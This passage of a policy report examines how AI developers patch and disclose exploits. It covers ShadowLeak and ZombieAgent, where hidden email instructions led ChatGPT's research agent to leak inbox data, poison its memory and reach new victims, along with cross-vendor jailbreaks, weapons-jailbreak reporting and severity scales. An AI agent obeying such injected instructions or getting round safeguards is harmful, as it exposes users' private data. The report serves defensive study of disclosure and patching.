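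Still, the update shows that the burden a safeguard places on users can fall after launch. Because Anthropic serves the model itself, it could start with strict rules and relax them for everyone later. It may ease the coding restrictions from the July patch in the same way, though repair requests are probably harder to sort than questions about lab results.

### ShadowLeak and its first fix

The ChatGPT case is a prompt injection. ChatGPT's Deep Research agent can browse the web and read a user's inbox if the user connects it. In 2025 the security company Radware found that an email with hidden instructions could make the agent send private information to an attacker. The user only had to ask for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's messages.

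Radware (2025) named the flaw ShadowLeak and reported that the simplest version of the attack worked about half the time, while an improved version did considerably better. Because the agent was centrally deployed on OpenAI's servers, the data never passed through the victim's own network, and customers could not see or block the attack themselves.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports, and Bugcrowd passed it to OpenAI the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged the flaw on September 3, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ShadowLeak*. Heise's *ShadowLeak* reports that the fix took around six weeks. Radware published its findings on September 18.

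That July, OpenAI had fixed CAISI's chain of flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. OpenAI could update both products centrally, so central deployment can't explain why one fix took a day and the other six weeks. The conventional bugs in CAISI's chain may have been easier to fix, and the priority OpenAI gave each report may also explain part of the difference.

### ZombieAgent gets round the fix

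ShadowLeak sent out stolen data by adding it to the address of a web page the attacker controlled. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI responded to such attacks by forbidding ChatGPT to modify web addresses. Radware then found a way to leak data without modifying addresses. It reported the method on September 26, eight days after publishing ShadowLeak, and three days later submitted a version that worked every time.

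Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and forwarded it to OpenAI on September 30. OpenAI fixed it on December 16, 77 days later. That is close to the 87-day median for ordinary software in the Moody's figures, although OpenAI's customers had nothing to install.

ZombieAgent also went further than ShadowLeak. It could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about a user between conversations, so the leak continued in later chats. It could also collect email addresses from the inbox and use them to reach new victims. OpenAI had tried to separate memory from connected accounts, but the separation worked in only one direction.

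The idea behind the bypass was about two years old. A security researcher described it publicly in 2023, according to the researcher's own account in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. The researcher also reported this type of leak to OpenAI early that year, but OpenAI showed little interest. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw, which Microsoft fixed in May 2023 by generally preventing the chat from loading images.

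OpenAI's first defense, introduced that December, checked whether each image was safe before displaying it (Willison, 2023, *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*). The researcher behind Embrace The Red later found ways around the check, and the Mac and iPhone apps didn't have it. OpenAI strengthened its defenses around August 2025. Microsoft's broader ban removed more functionality but left attackers fewer exceptions to exploit, at least for images.

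ZombieAgent is therefore a variant of ShadowLeak, and it shows whether OpenAI's fix generalized. Both attacks used hidden instructions and web requests to steal data, and ZombieAgent changed only how the requests carried the data. The fix had covered one way of encoding the data and missed another that was already public. A regression test built from published attacks might well have exposed the gap before Radware found it.

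### A rule that covers more variants

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a more general defense. A separate program scans the public web without access to anyone's conversations. The agent can open an address automatically only if this program has already found it. Otherwise, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve the request.

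This rule covers many variants because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. If an address was already public before the user's conversation, nobody can have written that user's secrets into it, however persuasive the malicious email is.

Even with the rule, an agent can still reveal a little through which public pages it opens, and Embrace The Red notes that a version of the 2023 idea remains possible, though harder. OpenAI's teams also have to apply the rule in every product, which they didn't do with the first defense. It isn't clear how much of the rule was new after ZombieAgent, because Embrace The Red dates the work behind the rule to about August 2025 and Radware doesn't say what OpenAI changed in December.

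OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company limits what an agent can do after an attacker has deceived it. Filters that check incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognizing one is much like recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and the rule on web addresses is meant for the rest.

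A simple rule against an action works best when honest users rarely need it. OpenAI can therefore block transfers of secrets to strangers, but Anthropic has a harder problem with code repair, because finding flaws in code helps both attackers and defenders.

### The two cases on five measures

| Measure | Fable 5 | ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first break | Two days at most, for a narrow bypass | Unknown for ShadowLeak; about eight weeks after the first fix for ZombieAgent |
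| Time to fix | 19 to 22 days, with the model offline for most of them | About six weeks, then 11 weeks |
| Lifetime of the exploit | About three days in public service | At least as long as each fix took |
| Cost of finding it | Not published, but the technique was simple | Not published |
| Success of variants after the patch | Not published | 100% in Radware's best version |

Anthropic's time to fix runs from when it learned of the bypass, between June 9 and June 12, to the model's return on July 1. This probably overstates the engineering time, since Anthropic couldn't restore the model until the government agreed. Users were exposed for only about three days because the model then went offline. OpenAI could also have shortened the exposure by suspending ChatGPT's access to email while it worked on a fix, but everyone who relied on the feature would have had to go without it.

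Both developers look worst on how well their fixes handle variants of the original exploit, which best predicts whether a patch will last. ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's first fix, and nobody has published how Anthropic's classifier performs against variants. There is also no data on how much effort it took to find the exploits, so we can't tell whether the patches made the next one harder to find. Anthropic fixed its exploit faster, but under pressure that few developers ever face.

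The cases are also a biased sample. Fable 5 attracted attention because a government intervened. ShadowLeak did because a security company that sells protection for AI agents publicized its discovery and then a bypass of the patch. Patches that work for years and exploits that criminals keep secret rarely make the news.

Two cases would be weak evidence about the average even if they had been chosen at random. Both fixes for the original flaws took more than two weeks. If only 22% of all fixes took that long, two randomly chosen fixes would both do so about 5% of the time. So even a random sample of two couldn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that nearly four in five fixes take two weeks or less.

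Two cases can still disprove a claim that allows no exceptions. ZombieAgent shows that central deployment doesn't guarantee a quick fix, and that a patch can fail against a variant researchers have already described publicly.

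## How a discovered flaw reaches those who can fix it

Anthropic and OpenAI could fix the exploits described in the last section because outsiders had found them and the companies learned of them. However fast the engineers work, a central fix protects every user only if the developer learns of the flaw, decides to act on it, and controls every affected copy of the model.

### Nowhere to send a jailbreak

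*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that, of 264 companies that sell AI products, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI in their policies. Most of these companies are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, but some of the largest developers have gaps too.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Those programs cover problems such as stolen company data and broken logins. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, gave a separate email address for problems with its models, and in October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

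Despite its silence, the company may have acted on the report, since OpenAI also fixed ShadowLeak without telling Radware. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether it is safe to publish. Nine months later, FAR.AI could still find chemical-weapons jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cheaply, though these may have differed from the one Barton-Cooper reported.

Google says disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content, but can't describe the method that produced the answer. Google doesn't promise to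 act on the feedback.

RapidResponseBench and Sangfor's filter updates show that a first fix can be quick, but adaptive attacks have beaten most published defenses, so a lasting fix may well need the long-term work that Google describes. Reports are still worth accepting, because a temporary block protects users in the meantime and engineers need examples to develop a lasting fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits is another reason developers may not acknowledge reports, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular failure to respond, and OpenAI and Anthropic accept some reports despite facing the same legal risk.

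### What the secrecy terms cover

The terms for reporting a flaw vary widely, even within one company. The table combines Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account with the bug bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | What the reporter may tell others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary software flaws | Anyone | May publish once Anthropic confirms in writing; may report similar flaws to other companies |
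| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone, unpaid | May publish once the timing is agreed; may report the same jailbreak to other companies |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks for chemical, biological and similar weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, the same subjects | Accepted applicants who sign a secrecy agreement | Nothing without consent |

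The open cyber channel began after the Fable 5 suspension, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure led to its better terms. They point out that jailbreaks for biological weapons are at least as dangerous but still fall under the strict agreement.

They also write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a weapons jailbreak. That is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose May policy excluded jailbreaks from the bounty but gave an email address for reporting them. Anthropic promised to acknowledge bounty reports within three business days, but it isn't clear that the promise covered jailbreaks sent to that address.

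Some secrecy about jailbreaks is reasonable, because publishing the details can help attackers even after a fix. A patch may leave variants open, and the same trick may still work on other companies' models. With an ordinary software bug, the details are harmless to anyone who has installed the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for full prompts and harmful outputs, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and to tell governments and other affected developers in private.

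The ban on telling other developers is the hardest term to defend. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models and the finder has signed an agreement with one of them, the other two may never hear of it. The finder's silence protects the first company's reputation but leaves the other two companies' models open to attackers who find the same jailbreak.

Open-ended secrecy also removes a source of pressure on companies to fix flaws. In ordinary software, researchers traditionally keep quiet for a few months and then publish, which gives the company a deadline. Even Anthropic's more generous terms leave the publication date largely to Anthropic. Some researchers respond by refusing to take part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News objected that a rejected participant would have no recourse and still couldn't speak publicly.

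### One report for several companies

A researcher whose jailbreak works on a dozen systems could spend a day or more filling in forms to report it, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Their tool, FLARE-AI, lets the researcher write one report and choose who should receive it. It suggests relevant developers, security agencies and public databases. The form has six required questions and can grow to about 30 questions in total.

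While designing *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and there was little sign that developers pass reports on to their competitors. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version or how the reporter accessed it. Developers need these details because a model like Claude comes in many versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, their own programs or other companies' products. A developer that tests the wrong version may conclude that a reported jailbreak doesn't work.

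One recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. Its staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and arrange disclosure where needed. They can also issue public notices and catalog numbers for the flaws, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

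FLARE-AI launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up fixes. It could make the rest of the process worse if it produces many weak reports. A stock of unpatched jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, so by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report and leaves it on the researcher's computer.

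Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) discussed the burden of sorting reports in *From bugs to bypasses*, a set of proposals published in September 2025. Professional Security describes two kinds of program in the proposals, one that pays bounties and one that only accepts disclosures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the officials advised developers to define what counts as a success, fix the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. The officials did not settle how to grade severity or how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models.

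*Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that adapting existing security reporting to AI is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a flaw in an AI system. A jailbreak that works on every large model, for example, isn't one company's mistake. But a coordinator can notify everyone without first deciding whose fault the flaw is, so the objection applies more to assigning responsibility than to sharing reports.

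### Learning without a report

Criminals don't report the exploits they find, so developers also need to look for exploits in their own traffic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) described a method that Anthropic had used since June. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation and report whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

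On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. It also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both miss. A jailbreak that gets Claude to treat a request as innocent might also get it to classify the conversation as innocent.

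The false positive rate was 1%. If harmful conversations are rare, most flags will still be false alarms, so human reviewers need the urgency rating. But the method can reveal an exploit that no outsider would report, and a developer can use it only on a model it serves itself.

### How serious is it?

A developer with many reports has to decide which to fix first. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among its partners, according to Quartz (2026). The level depends on four scores:

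- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Anthropic adds the scores to get the level. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points works roughly like multiplying risks. If each point tripled the risk (again an invented figure), one more point on each of two axes would make a jailbreak nine times as serious. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is.

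Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a free logging tool that a huge number of programs used. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated high on the scale because it would have given attackers something new and dangerous. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and attackers gain nothing.

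This makes sense as a measure of harm, but a rating can go out of date quickly. Weak safeguards at one developer can also lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks at all the others, if an easily jailbroken rival counts as a tool attackers already have. Anthropic applies a similar baseline to Fable 5's classifiers, which should block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. As those models improve, the classifiers will therefore need to block less.

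The fourth axis, discoverability, gives a public technique the full score and gives zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. But the developer can't know whether someone else has also found the confidential technique, as sometimes happens with software flaws. A researcher who feels ignored can also raise a jailbreak's severity on this axis by posting it.

### Developers grading themselves

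Under the draft scale, a developer can raise the calculated level but never lower it. A developer might raise it if the jailbreak has no quick fix, becomes more dangerous in combination with another open flaw, or has already produced something exceptionally harmful. The rule prevents a company from overriding a high level with a lower one, but it does little about bias in the four scores used to calculate it, which require judgment.

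Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to underrate the severity of flaws, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. In their experience, a flaw that one company considers critical may hardly interest another. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, has personal contacts at several developers, but those developers still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. Researchers have the opposite bias, since their bounties and reputations depend on severe findings. An independent grader could help correct both biases.

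One proposal would let an outside expert hear appeals, and any company that overruled the expert would have to include the case in published statistics. In the longer term, the same proposal would create an independent clearinghouse to accept reports, grade them, notify every affected company and set a limited period of secrecy.

CNAS would give much of this work to the US government's CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models across the industry, and grade them on four similar axes. One axis measures whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or also for an agent's long task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this. A government grader has no product to defend, but the National Security Agency also breaks into foreign computers, so some researchers may not want to give it working exploits.

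In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own jailbreak rating, based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared scale would help companies and governments discuss the same jailbreak, which they failed to do before the Fable 5 suspension. But a rating speeds up fixes only if it triggers something, such as a deadline or a decision by someone with the authority to withdraw a feature. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' broader safety frameworks sometimes lack clear decision authority and truly independent audits.

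### One jailbreak, eight services

On April 25, 2025, CERT/CC published a notice about two jailbreaks, each of which worked on many companies' chatbots with almost no change in wording. One used fictional scenarios and affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The other alternated between forbidden and ordinary questions and affected seven of the eight.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) includes the date on which it notified each of seven companies.

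| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Called it a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's design |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | 17 | None |

According to the notice, various companies had changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but the entries for individual companies don't confirm this. Six of the seven companies are listed as "unknown", and DeepSeek is listed as unaffected by the first jailbreak even though the notice names it among the affected services. The coordination therefore informed competitors about the jailbreaks, but the public couldn't tell which companies had fixed which ones. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, so the companies may have treated them as less urgent than a dangerous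 one.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks as coordination problems rather than one company's bugs. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had already called for a process by which developers would tell each other about serious risks and how to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum now has an information-sharing mechanism for its six members. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed them in June as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose model was the cheapest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, is not on the list. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the mechanism.

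If providers don't share fixes, attackers can switch to another provider. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same jailbreak tests on 54 models. In November 2026, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone whose jailbreak stops working on Astra may do better by trying Gemini than by looking for a variant that still works on Astra. For an attacker who can switch freely, a patch removes only whatever help the patched model would have given beyond the best alternative.

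Attackers can't get around a prompt injection fix by switching to another company's model. An attacker who wants to steal email through a victim's ChatGPT account has to defeat ChatGPT, so OpenAI's fixes for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent protected ChatGPT users regardless of what other companies did.

### Old versions and downloaded copies

A fix may not reach all of a company's own models. OpenAI, for example, kept offering programmers the more vulnerable March 2023 version of GPT-4 after updating the model. AI companies keep old versions available because an update can break software that customers have built and tested around them.

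Retraining a model to fix a flaw improves only that version, so the developer would have to repeat the work for the others. A safety classifier can protect several versions at once, as long as the developer applies it to every route customers use to access them. This is a reason to patch with a classifier first, even if retraining gives a better result later.

A developer cannot fix every copy of a model once its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are available to download. The developer can release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one. They can also retrain their copy to remove its refusals, and test attacks on it without anyone watching.

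Models that anyone can download are less capable than the best centrally served ones, which gives central patches much of their value. CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap holds, stopping a jailbreak on the newest closed model keeps its most advanced abilities from attackers for about eight months, until they can get similar help from a downloaded model. Defenders can use that time to find and repair the software flaws that the new abilities expose. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, which may delay poorer attackers for longer.

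### Which delays are technical?

Most of the obstacles to learning about a flaw are policy rather than technical, in the sense that a company could remove them next week without inventing anything. It can set up an inbox, assign someone to answer it and let researchers warn other developers. This costs money, especially if many reports are poor, but Anthropic's cyber channel shows that at least one leading developer considers it affordable. Finding exploits that nobody reports is more of a technical problem, because it depends on how well monitoring recognizes misuse.

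The decision to act is also mostly a matter of policy, although engineers need time to reproduce a jailbreak and measure how much it helps an attacker. Building a first patch is technical but can be quick. Making a patch that also stops variants without blocking honest users is the difficult technical part, and Google's argument about long-term work is strongest here.

How far a warning or a fix spreads depends partly on engineering and partly on policy. A company could withdraw an old model version tomorrow if it were willing to put up with customer complaints. Competitors could test each other's reported jailbreaks within hours of hearing about them. In the CERT/CC case, Meta heard 12 days after the first companies, and X heard 33 days after them. The notice gives no reason for the delays, and the reporters may have tested those services later, but sending the same message to two more companies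 is not an engineering problem. Publishing a model's weights is also a policy decision, and the only one here that the developer can't reverse when someone finds a flaw.
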